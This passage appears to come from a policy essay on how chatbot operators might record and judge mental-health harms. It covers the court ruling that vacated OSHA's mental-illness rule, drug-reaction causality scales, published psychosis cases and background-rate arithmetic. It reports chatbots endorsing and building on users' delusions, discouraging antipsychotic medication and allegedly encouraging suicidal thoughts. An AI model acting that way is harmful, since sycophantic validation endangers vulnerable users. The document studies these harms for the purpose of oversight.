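On July 21, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, set aside the penalty and vacated the mental illness rule. Judge Wilson (2026), in *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, held that Congress had never authorised OSHA to make employers record mental illnesses, and he did not decide which expert was right.

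The 1970 statute lets OSHA require records of "work-related deaths, injuries and illnesses", apart from minor injuries that need only first aid. It doesn't define illness. Wilson reasoned that "illnesses" should be read like the neighbouring word "injuries", and that first aid, loss of consciousness and restricted motion most naturally describe physical harm. Nearby provisions deal with toxic materials, machines and other physical dangers. Most of the dictionaries he consulted from around 1970 did not expressly mention non-physical conditions. OSHA cited one whose definition covered an "unhealthy condition of body or mind", but Wilson considered it unreliable.

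Wilson conceded that OSHA's reading "may be plausible". That concession would once have helped OSHA, because courts used to defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges must choose the reading they consider best.

The labour lawyer Andrew Strom objects that the dictionaries didn't exclude mental illness either. He also argues that Congress must have expected knowledge about occupational illness to grow, and that it could have changed the law at any time in the 25 years the rule was in force. Matt Ford adds, in The New Republic's *The Federal Circuit Court That Doesn’t Think Mental Illness Is Real*, that modern medicine no longer treats physical and mental illness as completely different. These are good objections to the court's reading of a statute. The decision is little help in judging whether such a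 rule would be workable for chatbots, because the court did not find that work cannot cause mental illness, or that nobody can judge whether it has.

The government has not defended the rule on its merits since then. On September 4, the Secretary of Labor asked the same judges to reconsider only the remedy, arguing that they could cancel ExxonMobil's penalty but that a challenge to the rule itself had to start in a lower court. The petition did not ask them to change their interpretation of the statute, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026). If the judges grant the petition, the rule would be reinstated, but their interpretation would still bind courts in the three states. If they refuse, OSHA would have trouble enforcing the rule anywhere. Fisher Phillips' *Federal Appeals Court Strikes Down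 OSHA’s Workplace Mental Illness Recordkeeping Rule* notes that state rules may still require employers to record mental illnesses.

Legislators writing a rule for chatbots can avoid this dispute by putting the word "mental" in the statute. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also leaves the word out.

#### Who chooses the expert

ExxonMobil could reject three providers, dispute a fourth and write the summary for a fifth because it both had to make the entry and decided whose opinion counted. A chatbot operator would have even more power because it also holds the conversations. It could send a consultant twenty mild messages out of thousands and truthfully report that the consultant saw nothing alarming.

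Calhoun agreed with the company that Employee 1's family doctor lacked the experience the rule requires. The doctor had spent one month of his training in psychiatry, and he had diagnosed PTSD about three weeks after the fire, before the diagnosis was possible. A clinician who treated Employee 3 testified that the employee had attributed his symptoms to the explosion, "so we went with that". Professionals can often tell that a patient is ill more reliably than they can tell why, and their opinion about the cause may only repeat what the patient suspects.

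Calhoun's test for a qualified professional is worth adopting. ExxonMobil wanted to require a certificate or specialisation in mental health, and OSHA wanted to accept anyone whose licence allowed them to make the diagnosis. Calhoun looked for people immersed in diagnosing and treating mental illness. Both social workers met that test, but the two family doctors did not, even though one had long experience with veterans.

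For chatbots, the operator should enter a case as soon as one such professional links it to the product. If the operator disagrees, it could add a second opinion to the entry, but not use that opinion to remove the entry. The second reviewer should see the complete conversations and the same evidence as the first professional, and should state whether they examined the person. In serious cases, a regulator could choose the reviewer from its own list and bill the operator.

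### When the chatbot makes an old illness worse

Many people who report harm from chatbots were ill before they used one. More than half of the users who described their own experiences to the Human Line Project had a psychiatric diagnosis, so a rule that ignored existing illnesses would lose most of them. OSHA does count such cases. An old condition is significantly aggravated if a workplace event leads to any of these outcomes:

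- death, if the old condition would probably not have been fatal otherwise
- loss of consciousness, on the same terms
- at least one day away from work, on restricted work or in a different job that would not have happened otherwise
- medical treatment where the person needed none before, or a change of treatment that the event made necessary

Suppose the woman in the invented case has bipolar disorder and had been well for eight years on one medication. After six weeks of nightly conversations she becomes manic, and her doctor adds a second drug. Her illness began long before she used the chatbot, so it counts as pre-existing. The new prescription is a change of treatment, which meets the fourth condition if the conversations made it necessary.

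Her chat log might help settle that. If she began by asking for recipes at nine in the evening, stayed up later each week, and wrote nothing unusual until the fourth week, the conversations may have deprived her of the sleep that kept her well. But mania also makes people sleep less and talk more. If she was sending dozens of messages about her mission at three in the morning on the first night, the episode had probably begun already. The chatbot could still have made it longer or more severe, but that effect would not meet OSHA's test if she would have needed the second drug anyway.

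The doctor would also need to know whether she had stopped taking her medication, started an antidepressant or been bereaved. Even then, nobody could know whether she would have relapsed without the chatbot, because bipolar disorder often returns without any obvious trigger.

A rule that demands proof of this in each case can miss a real harm entirely. Imagine that 100 of a chatbot's users with bipolar disorder would relapse in a given year without it, and that using it raises the number to 150. The chatbot is responsible for 50 relapses, but nobody can tell which 50. For any one of the 150 users, the chance that the relapse would not have happened otherwise is

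(150 − 100) / 150 = 1/3

This assumes that the chatbot only adds relapses and never prevents one. If the rule required the chatbot to be more likely than not the deciding cause, and nothing else distinguished the users, the operator would record none of the 150 cases. Under those conditions, cases would qualify only if the chatbot more than doubled the risk of relapse.

OSHA's four outcomes are therefore more useful than its causal wording. An operator can use outcomes such as new treatment, lost days or death to judge whether a person is worse off than before. The threshold would have to rise from one lost day to the seven already proposed for the operator's log. The causal test should require only that the conversations may have contributed to the change.

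### Why reporting can't wait for a court

The wrongful death suits against chatbot companies show how long it would take to meet the strictest standard. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become dependent on one of its characters and that the company had failed to protect him. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, before any trial, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas.

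A settlement ends a case without deciding what caused the death. If operators had to report only deaths that a court had linked to a chatbot, about fifteen months of litigation in Florida would have produced no report. The families may have had excellent reasons to settle, and they had no obligation to go to trial for the public's benefit.

*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how much the two sides can disagree about causation. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued in California that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, arguing that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

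A jury might need weeks of expert testimony to weigh these arguments, but a reporting rule doesn't require weighing them. Both sides agree that he died and that he had discussed suicide with the chatbot. That is enough to conclude that the chatbot *may* have contributed to his death, even if OpenAI is right about everything else. His earlier suicidal thoughts would not rule out a link under OSHA's aggravation test either, because that test is meant for people who were already ill.

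Courts also see an unusual selection of cases. A family has to know about the conversations, obtain them, find a lawyer and be willing to discuss the death publicly. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation unless an exception applies, so some families with strong evidence may never sue. Litigation is also slow, even when little money is at stake. More than four and a half years passed between the Baytown fire and the ruling on a $691 penalty.

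Operators may fear that a report will become evidence against them. A chatbot rule should therefore include the same no-fault notice as OSHA's rule. Lawyers could still ask to see the report, but the notice would make clear to judges and journalists that filing it was not an admission of fault.

### Choosing a standard and wording the entry

An operator could use a weaker standard for its duty to log events than for its duty to report them to an authority. It would log an event if a user, relative, clinician or staff member suspected a link to the chatbot. It would report an event if the chatbot was a possible contributor, meaning that someone can point to something in the conversations, or in the hours and intensity of use, that could plausibly have started the event or made it worse. If the operator has deleted the conversations, it should report the event anyway, because otherwise it could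 avoid reporting by deleting them.

The main objection is that "may have contributed" is easy to satisfy. Someone who is depressed and talks to a chatbot every day will usually have said something sad to it. The severity threshold excludes most of these cases, but many of the remaining reports would concern people who would have become as ill without the chatbot. That is acceptable for early warning, as long as nobody treats the reports as findings that the chatbot caused the harm.

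The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that uses software to collect and classify news stories. In entries about suicides, the software's explanations have described a chatbot's use as having directly led to the death, although the news stories reported only what a family alleged in a lawsuit. No court found direct causation in the Character.AI cases that settled.

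An operator can avoid this by recording who suspects the link, and on what evidence, in separate fields from the event itself. In the invented case, the operator might first record that the woman's brother attributes a manic episode to six weeks of nightly use, that a doctor treated her, and that nobody has yet assessed the cause. If a psychiatrist later examines her and grades the link on a drug safety scale such as the Naranjo or WHO-UMC scale, the operator would add the grade with its date and leave the brother's statement unchanged.

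## Judging the cause of a single case

A psychiatrist who examined the woman in the invented case could grade the chatbot's role in her episode with the methods clinicians use for suspected drug reactions. These methods exist because experts often disagree when they rely on judgment alone. Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, asked two physicians and four pharmacists to classify 63 published cases as definite, probable, possible or doubtful reactions. Any two of them agreed on only 41% to 57% of the cases. Six weeks later they judged the same cases again using ten scored questions, and agreed on 83% to 92%.

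The ten questions became the Naranjo scale, one of the two most common methods. The points below follow the standard form, the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*. The last column shows how well each question suits a chatbot.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | Does it suit a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do earlier reports establish this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, but experts dispute the answer |
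| 2. Did the event start after the exposure? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Yes, if someone can date the start |
| 3. Did it improve after the patient stopped, or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Partly, because other things often change too |
| 4. Did it return when the exposure resumed? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Partly, because the model may have changed |
| 5. Could something else have caused it alone? | −1 | +2 | 0 | Yes, and something else usually could |
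| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | No |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Only after defining a dose |
| 9. Did the patient react this way to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Yes, for people who have used chatbots before |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Partly, because psychosis has no laboratory test |

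Totals run from −4 to 13. A score of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means probably, 1 to 4 means possibly, and 0 or less means the link is doubtful.

The other common method comes from WHO-UMC, short for the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, its partner in Sweden for international drug monitoring. It has no points. The assessor picks the category that fits best:

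| Category | What the case looks like |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing and the recovery after stopping both point to the drug, nothing else explains the event, and the event is an objective, specific disorder. It also returned on re-exposure, unless the case was already convincing. |
| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the patient recovered as expected after stopping. |
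| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event. |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and something else offers a plausible explanation. |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more information and is waiting for it. |
| Unassessable | The information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can supply it. |

Most reports are rated "possible" or "probable", so assessors usually start with one of these and move up or down if the evidence doesn't fit. A chatbot case could hardly ever be rated "certain", because that category is for events that themselves point to the drug, such as a severe allergic reaction minutes after a penicillin injection. Delusions have many causes, so they would not qualify even if they came back every time someone returned to the chatbot.

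### How well assessors agree

Later studies found less agreement than Naranjo and colleagues did. The Liverpool tool rearranges the Naranjo questions into a flowchart. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators tried it on 37 published cases, and their kappa (agreement beyond chance) was 0.43. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), four experienced assessors judged 48 cases from South African hospitals. Kappa was only 0.27 with the Liverpool tool but 0.61 with the WHO-UMC categories, so a more explicit method isn't necessarily more consistent. With both methods, one assessor favoured "probable", another "possible" and a third "unlikely".

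Practice seems to help assessors agree. In *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* (2026), three pharmacists, each with more than ten years' experience, missed a modest target for agreement on their first five practice cases. They discussed their differences, met the target on five more, and then reached a kappa of 0.75 over 325 assessments using the WHO-UMC categories.

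None of these studies involved chatbots, and results for chatbot cases would probably be worse. Naranjo and colleagues found that assessors disagreed most about alternative causes, which are present in nearly every psychiatric case. Their 63 cases also came from medical journals, whose reports are far more detailed than a brother's letter.

An operator with thousands of reports might want software to do the scoring. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (2026) tested language models on drug reports. The model that came closest to human assessors often disagreed with them on the questions that matter most for a chatbot. It agreed with them only 53% to 64% of the time on timing, alternative causes and objective evidence, and less often on whether earlier reports had established the reaction.

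Assessors could agree closely on the grades and still be wrong. Naranjo and colleagues had no independent way to know which of their 63 events the drugs had caused, so they compared the scores with three experts' opinions. WHO-UMC states that causality assessment cannot prove a link or measure how much a drug contributed.

### Which questions work for a chatbot

Experts would disagree about the scale's first question, which asks for *conclusive* reports. Kumari and Otermans (2026) write in *Chatbot psychosis* that the phenomenon is "no longer just a hypothesis", though they rely largely on media reports and personal accounts. Au Yeung and colleagues consider causation unproven. Given this disagreement, the cautious answer is no.

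The questions about blood levels and placebos have no sensible equivalent for chatbots. A placebo looks like the drug but lacks its active ingredient, and a chatbot's active ingredient is the conversation. Without these two questions, a chatbot case can score at most 11 points instead of 13. It could still reach "definite" in principle, but only if nearly every other answer favoured a link.

Dose could mean hours of use, number of messages or what the messages contain. A programmer who spends ten hours a day debugging code with a chatbot has a higher dose by the first two measures than a man whose chatbot tells him for twenty minutes each night that he is a prophet, but a lower dose by the third. The measures are also hard to separate. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that conversations in its sample continued for more than twice as long after a message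 expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. An assessor should therefore record hours and content separately, and note which of them changed before the person got worse.

Resuming use is a poor test of cause if the operator has replaced the model in the meantime. If the delusions don't return, the new model may be safer than the old one. If they do return, the cause may be something both models share, or something about the person.

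### Scoring a published case

The best-known case shows how much a judgement about cause depends on the assessor. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional, "Ms. A", who had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but had never been psychotic or manic. She took an antidepressant and methylphenidate, a stimulant. After 36 hours on call without sleep, she began using GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, for everyday questions. She also asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

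She stayed up another night with the chatbot. It warned her it could not replace her brother, but it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it assured her she wasn't crazy. A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors gave her antipsychotics, withheld the stimulant and tapered the antidepressant. Her delusions disappeared, and she went home after seven days.

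Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, she lost sleep while flying and again believed she was in contact with her brother. She returned to hospital, restarted the antipsychotic and went home three days later with no lasting delusions.

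Here is how two assessors might score her first episode. The strict one gives points only for evidence that separates the chatbot from other causes, and the generous one accepts any answer that the published facts allow:

| Question | Strict | Generous | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | 0 | +1 | They disagree about whether existing reports are conclusive |
| 2. Started after exposure | +2 | +2 | She became deluded while using the chatbot |
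| 3. Improved after stopping | 0 | +1 | She stopped the chatbot and the stimulant, and started an antipsychotic |
| 4. Returned after resuming | 0 | +2 | She had also resumed the stimulant, stopped the antipsychotic and lost sleep |
| 5. Other sufficient causes | −1 | 0 | The generous assessor isn't sure that lost sleep and a stimulant were enough |
| 6. Placebo | 0 | 0 | No equivalent |
| 7. Blood level | 0 | 0 | No equivalent |
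| 8. Dose | 0 | +1 | GPT-5 encouraged her less, and her second stay was shorter |
| 9. Earlier reactions | 0 | 0 | She had never used a chatbot before |
| 10. Objective evidence | 0 | +1 | They disagree about whether a psychiatric examination is objective |
| **Total** | **1 (possible)** | **8 (probable)** | |

The same facts put the case one point above "doubtful" or one point below "definite", depending on how strict the assessor is. The return of symptoms accounts for two of the seven points between the totals, and five other questions account for one each. An even stricter assessor could argue that Ms. A was already becoming ill when she asked about an AI version of her brother, and answer "don't know" to the timing question. The strict total would then fall to −1, or "doubtful". To reach "definite", an assessor would have to rule out any other sufficient cause, which the report doesn't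 support. Pierre and colleagues list her mood disorder, stimulant, lost sleep and tendency to magical thinking as possible contributors. A psychiatrist not involved in the case told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

Naranjo and colleagues recommend scoring each suspected drug separately and treating the one with the highest score as the most likely cause. Psychosis is a known side effect of stimulants, so both assessors would give the stimulant a point for earlier reports. It would get the same points as the chatbot on the other questions, except that nobody reported a change of dose, so its total would be between 2 and 7. That range falls within the chatbot's range of 1 to 8, so the scale can't show which of the two was the more likely cause.

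The WHO-UMC categories give more consistent results in this case. Both assessors could agree on "possible", because something else could also explain the episode. To choose "probable", they would have to consider lost sleep and a stimulant *unlikely* explanations for psychosis. But "possible" covers most psychiatric cases, so a reviewer learns little about a case from that grade. An operator should store the answer to each question along with the grade, so that a later reviewer can see whether two "possible" cases have anything else in common.

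Pierre and colleagues conclude from the chat logs that the chatbot clearly helped the woman's first delusions to form. But when she relapsed, the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement, which they take as support for the view that its role was more coincidental than causal. On the Naranjo scale, however, the same relapse can add two points towards judging the chatbot to be the cause.

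### Why recovery in hospital proves little

When someone recovers after stopping a drug, the recovery is evidence that the drug caused the harm only if little else changed. A patient admitted to hospital loses access to the chatbot, but also takes medication, sleeps, stops using recreational drugs and gets away from whatever was stressful at home.

The man Shah and Morrin describe had slept about five hours in six nights after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. In hospital he received an antipsychotic, sleeping tablets and psychological therapy, under a care plan that included "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks. He later refused the antipsychotic and kept improving, which suggests he no longer needed it by then. His improvement doesn't show which of the other changes helped, or whether the episode would have ended without any of them. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more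 likely cause and the chatbot's contribution speculative.

Better evidence would come from people who are still at home, and haven't started any treatment, when they stop using the chatbot. If a woman's delusions fade during a week without her phone, and she takes no new medication, the chatbot is more likely to be the cause. She may also sleep better that week, but that doesn't rule out the chatbot if the conversations had kept her awake.

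The evidence that amphetamine can cause psychosis shows what a convincing causal link looks like. In 1958, the London psychiatrist Philip Connell described 42 patients with amphetamine psychosis. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), experimenters later gave volunteers high doses and produced psychosis within hours or days, and it went away within days after the volunteers stopped taking the drug. It would be unethical to run a similar experiment that used a chatbot to induce delusions.

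Diagnostic manuals distinguish a drug-induced disorder from an independent one partly by whether it outlasts intoxication and withdrawal. This rule does not transfer well to chatbots, because a drug leaves the body, while people remember what a chatbot told them and can reread it. If a delusion continues for months after the last message, the chatbot could still have started it.

### When the illness comes first

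Someone in the early stages of mania sleeps little, has racing thoughts and wants to talk, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Heavy chatbot use can therefore be one of the first symptoms. A relative who notices the chatbot use before the other symptoms may wrongly conclude that it began before the mania.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case in which the order of events is fairly clear. A 19-year-old man believed that online media contained coded messages about his mission. His doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. He began spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot only after that, during weeks when he improved little. The chatbot can't have started his psychosis, but it could have helped keep it going.

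The Naranjo scale works badly for such a case because it has only one question about timing. The man would lose a point because his illness began before the heavy use, even if the chatbot later made it worse. For chatbots, the assessor should answer that question twice, once for the start of the illness and once for any marked worsening.

The case of the 13-year-old girl in Aquilina's report is harder to judge. Her chat log went back three months, while her insomnia and bizarre behaviour had lasted a week, so her heavy use was not just a symptom of that episode. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to the chatbot. But she also had a viral illness and drank highly caffeinated energy drinks, and mood disorders ran in her family. About two months after the crisis she became depressed, and her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. That illness might have been developing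 before she sent her first message, or the lost sleep might have brought it on early.

Assessors can better judge the cause by dating the first symptoms from sources other than the chat log. Texts to friends, work emails, unusual purchases and a partner's memory of when the person stopped sleeping may show a change before the chatbot use increased. If the log is the only evidence, the illness will seem to have begun in the conversation even if it started earlier.

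### What chat logs add

A drug history records what someone took and when, but a chat log also preserves what the user asked for and how the product responded at each step. Ms. A's log shows that she raised the idea of an AI version of her brother and encouraged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot first expressed doubt, then supplied details that made the idea seem realistic. An assessor can conclude that she introduced the belief and the chatbot developed it.

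The assessor should at least check the log for who first mentioned the belief, whether the chatbot endorsed or challenged it, whether the user became more certain afterwards, and whether the user acted on what the chatbot had written. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* defines some of these, including labels for messages in which a chatbot endorses a delusion or dismisses evidence against it. Seven of the researchers labelled a sample of 560 messages by hand, with three rating each message, and reached a kappa of 0.61 across all 28 labels, so trained people can apply the labels fairly consistently.

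The link between a message and an action is often easier to establish than the link between a message and an illness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) allows a reader to mark a causal link only if there is explicit evidence that the user did something because of what the AI said or did in that conversation. A user who writes that they sent an email the chatbot drafted and that it backfired meets this rule, but one who only mentions a terrible decision last week does not.

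This rule would rarely produce a false accusation, but it would miss many real links because people seldom explain their reasons to a chatbot. Shah and Morrin's patient refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department and told his doctors that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. The transcript shows the chatbot discouraging the drug. His statement or the transcript alone would leave some doubt, but together they are good evidence that the chatbot contributed to his refusal, even if recreational drugs caused the mania.

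Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs to test whether chatbots influence deluded users or only echo them. They analysed the conversations of the same 19 people as *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, after software had marked each message as endorsing a delusion or not. Their model predicts whether the next message will endorse one from all the earlier messages that did. Each of these has an initial strength β, which fades with every turn:

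influence after *n* turns = β × e^(−λ*n*)

A larger λ means that the influence fades faster. The researchers fitted the model with and without the chatbot's influence on the user. The model fitted the data much better with this influence, so the chatbot's messages helped predict what users would write next, beyond what the users' own earlier messages predicted.

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot (β = 5.68, half-life 0.46 turns). The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted longer (β = 1.25, half-life 0.81 turns), and was the larger effect after about two turns. On average, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

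This is better evidence than a few alarming quotations, but it shows only that one thing predicts another. A user who was becoming more manic for an unrelated reason could send worse messages after the chatbot sent delusional ones, even if the chatbot's messages didn't cause the change. The labels describe what people wrote and don't measure how firmly they believed it. Because all 19 people had severe episodes that they or others linked to a chatbot, the result can't show how often chatbots have this effect on users in general.

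Logs can also be incomplete. Shah and Morrin had the full transcript of one conversation but could not rule out that the patient had told the chatbot in another conversation to be so supportive. An assessor needs the user's saved instructions, any memories the chatbot kept between conversations, and the model version. The operator is more likely than the family to have these.

Unlike a drug company, an operator that still has the old model can also rerun the conversation from any point and count how often the chatbot endorses the belief. If the chatbot does so in 95 of 100 reruns, the original reply was typical of the product. The reruns would not show how the user would have reacted to a different reply.

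### How Japan rates the exposure

Japan's rules for compensating workers with mental disorders start with the stress rather than the patient's recovery. The labour ministry's criteria, revised in September 2023, have three requirements. The worker must have a recognised mental disorder, must have been under strong psychological stress from work in roughly the six months before it began, and must not have become ill because of stress outside work or a personal vulnerability.

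Officials rate the stress as weak, medium or strong using a table of events, such as a serious accident, bullying by a manager or harassment by customers. They consider how workers in a similar position would generally experience the event, rather than how this worker did. Some exposures are strong by definition, including 160 hours of overtime in the month before the illness began. Several medium events can add up to a strong rating. If bullying lasted more than six months, officials consider all of it.

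A similar table for chatbots would solve part of the dose problem, since it would rate the content of conversations as well as their length. Telling someone to stop taking prescribed medication might be rated strong by definition. Agreeing once with an odd idea might be weak, but doing so every night for six weeks could be strong. For some of these ratings, an operator could borrow from *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), which scores chatbots from 1 to 10 on behaviours such as playing down symptoms. A 1 means the chatbot was suitably cautious, and a 10 means it repeatedly or explicitly minimised serious warning signs.

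Two features of the Japanese criteria would do harm if copied. The first is judging stress by its effect on a typical person. This makes sense when an employer has to treat its staff alike, but a chatbot talks to one person at a time and may have been told that this person has bipolar disorder. A reply that is harmless to most people can be dangerous to that user. The second is the requirement to exclude personal vulnerability, which would leave out many of the people most at risk. Japan has softened its approach to existing illnesses. Before 2023, workers whose illness got worse could generally receive compensation only after an extreme event. Now strong stress from work can be enough if a medical expert finds that it worsened the illness beyond its natural course.

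### Scales proposed for chatbots

Researchers have begun to classify the chatbot's role, but the existing schemes do not give a probability that it caused the harm. The preliminary taxonomy in *Digital Adverse Events* includes a category for the presumed mechanism, but the paper's abstract reports no test of whether assessors using the taxonomy agree with each other.

The scheme that Bergson and colleagues used has been tested, at least on a small scale. It divides the chatbot's role into four categories. A catalyst brings on new symptoms in someone who was healthy, an amplifier worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas, a co-author develops a harmful story with the user, and an object is merely what the delusion is about. Two raters applied these categories to the notes of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They agreed 83.3% of the time, and a third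 rater settled the disagreements. The chatbot was classified as an amplifier in 18 cases, an object in six and a catalyst in three, and one case fitted no category.

Those figures warrant caution. The raters worked from clinical notes without chat logs. This may be why they found no co-authors, since that role is visible mainly in the conversation. Because most patients fell into one category, the raters would often agree by chance alone. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated the system.

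The categories are still useful alongside a WHO-UMC grade because they describe the chatbot's role, while the grade rates the strength of the causal link. Ms. A's first episode could be graded "possible" and categorized as "amplifier" or "co-author". The woman in the invented case might also be "possible" and "amplifier" if her log showed the chatbot agreeing that it was conscious and had chosen her. If it had denied this every night for six weeks, "object" would fit better, and her psychiatrist would have more reason to look for the cause elsewhere.

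## Comparing reports with what chance would produce

A psychiatrist judging the woman's episode alone can't get much further than a grade of "possible". An operator with a thousand such reports can also check whether that is more than it would have received if the chatbot had harmed nobody. This check requires the background rate, which is how often the same event happens in the same population without the exposure.

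### Deaths to expect from a harmless chatbot

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's total as 1.2 billion weekly users. The global suicide rate in 2021, the latest year with WHO estimates, was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). Rounding the rate to 9 gives

1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 deaths a year

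or about 300 a day. This is how many users would die by suicide if the products had no effect on anyone. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* adds that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may have attempted it, which would mean over two million attempts a year among users.

Most of these people would have used a chatbot shortly before they died, because the figure counts weekly users, and some would have told it how they felt. If one bereaved family in a thousand found such a conversation and wrote to the company, the company would receive 108 letters a year. Even if every letter were accurate, the number of letters would not be evidence that the chatbot had contributed to any of the deaths.

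The calculation assumes that the number of users stays near 1.2 billion all year and that the 2021 rate still holds. Above all, it assumes that users resemble the world's population, which they probably don't. The global rate includes children too young to have an account. Rates also vary widely by region. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) lists rates from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa. The expected number of deaths is 48,000 at the lower rate and 138,000 at the higher one.

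### Why random variation is the smaller problem

Suppose a chatbot had 1.2 billion users, of whom 108,000 would be expected to die by suicide each year, and it raised that rate by 5%. That would be 5,400 extra deaths a year. If the deaths are independent, the yearly total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number, which is about 330. The excess would be 16 times that, so anyone with accurate figures for deaths and the background rate could easily see it.

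The number of suicides among users is unknown, because death certificates don't mention chatbots and an operator usually sees only that someone has stopped using an account. Small differences between users and other people could also produce a 5% excess of suicides. Worldwide, men die by suicide at roughly twice the rate of women. If the ratio were exactly two, a chatbot whose users were 57.5% male would have a 5% higher suicide rate among its users than one with equal numbers of men and women, even if neither chatbot did any harm.

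Users may also differ from other people in their mental health. In a survey of 20,847 American adults, *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* found that people who used generative AI every day had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. AI use may cause depression, but depressed people may use AI more, and something else, such as losing a job, could lead to both. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. Heavy users would therefore probably have a higher suicide rate than other people even if chatbots were harmless.

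A total that matches the background rate would not show that a chatbot was harmless either. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that a small proportion of users have said an AI companion prevented a suicide attempt. If a chatbot prevented 3,000 deaths in a year and contributed to 3,000 others, the total would still match the background rate.

Chance matters much more for small products. If a companion app has a million users, the expected number of suicides among them is 90 a year, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. A 5% excess would be four or five deaths, too few to notice, although a doubling of the rate would stand out. Small operators would have to pool their figures to detect smaller increases.

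### Observed and expected numbers

The simplest method divides the number of events that people observed by the number that the background rate predicts:

expected events = users × years of use × background rate

A ratio of 1 means there were exactly as many events as expected. Suppose a companion app has 2 million adult users in a country where 30 in every 100,000 adults go into hospital with a first psychotic episode each year. About 600 of the app's users would do so each year even if the app had no effect. If the operator has received 45 reports of such admissions, the ratio is 0.075.

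This low ratio is not reassuring, because most families would never think of writing to the operator. If families report fewer than 7.5% of admissions unrelated to the app, then 45 reports are more than chance would produce. But 700 reports would be alarming in any case, because chance would produce fewer even if every family wrote in. A high ratio based on spontaneous reports is therefore a reason to investigate, but a low one is very weak evidence that the app is safe.

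The two numbers must also measure the same event. An operator can't compare first hospital admissions with a background rate that includes relapses, or with the share of users whose messages contain signs of psychosis in a given week.

To calculate the expected number, an outside researcher would need the operator's monthly user counts by country, age group and sex, and preferably by hours of use. Under Colorado's draft rules, operators would instead report the total number of conversations, which is a poor substitute because one person can have thousands.

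### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can avoid many of the differences between users and non-users by comparing periods of heavy and light use in the same person. A woman's sex, genes and childhood are the same in March as in September, so they can't explain why she became ill in one month rather than the other.

Suppose that 200 people each had one manic episode last year, and that each used a chatbot heavily for three months and lightly for nine. If use made no difference, about 50 episodes would have begun in the heavy months and 150 in the light ones. If 80 began in the heavy months and 120 in the light ones, the rates are

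80 / 3 = 26.7 episodes per heavy month

120 / 9 = 13.3 episodes per light month

and episodes were twice as frequent during heavy use.

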